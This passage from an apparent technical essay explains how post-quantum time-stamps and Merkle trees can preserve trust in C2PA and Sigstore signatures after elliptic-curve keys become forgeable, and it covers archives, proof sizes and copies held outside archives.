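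Replacing the roots protects new outputs but not old ones. Suppose that on some date *F* a forger becomes able to calculate private keys from elliptic-curve public keys. He reads Acme's and Authority T's public keys from their certificates, calculates the matching private keys, signs a new picture and dates it 1 March 2027. Destroying the old private keys doesn't prevent this, because he can calculate them. The forgery and the genuine harbour picture both pass every check, so the newspaper can't tell which is genuine.

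A post-quantum time-stamp on the harbour picture's record solves this if it is made before *F*, because it shows that the record existed when nobody could yet have forged it. A time-stamp made after *F* proves little, since a forger could have got one too. Verifiers should therefore accept a signature made with an old algorithm only if it has a post-quantum time-stamp from before a cut-off date, and C2PA should set that date before *F*.

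Nobody will know *F* in advance. The weakness is already there to be found, and a criminal or government that found it would probably keep it secret. Archives should therefore get new time-stamps soon rather than wait for a public demonstration.

The work is fairly light as long as the hash function is sound, and SHA-256 seems safe from these findings. One of NIST's post-quantum standards, SLH-DSA, can use SHA-256 as its main component, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the standards are unaffected. An archive can therefore stamp the old time-stamp tokens without opening the pictures. Acme could put a year's output, 365 million records, into one Merkle tree and buy a single time-stamp. Each picture's proof would need 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

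Sigstore could do this even more easily because its log is already a Merkle tree. One post-quantum signature and time-stamp over the log's current root hash would cover every signature already in the log, although each verifier would need an inclusion proof linking the signature being checked to that hash.

In C2PA's format, a later timestamp in an update manifest doesn't renew an earlier one. Verifiers would have to be able to read renewed timestamps before C2PA dropped the old algorithms. Until then, an archive can keep separate evidence records beside its files.

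Copies outside archives are harder to protect. A reader who saved the harbour picture in 2027 has a file with only the original time-stamp, and won't think of renewing it. Acme could publish the proofs on its website, where verifiers could look them up by the record's hash. If Acme closes, this will work only if someone else has kept the proofs.
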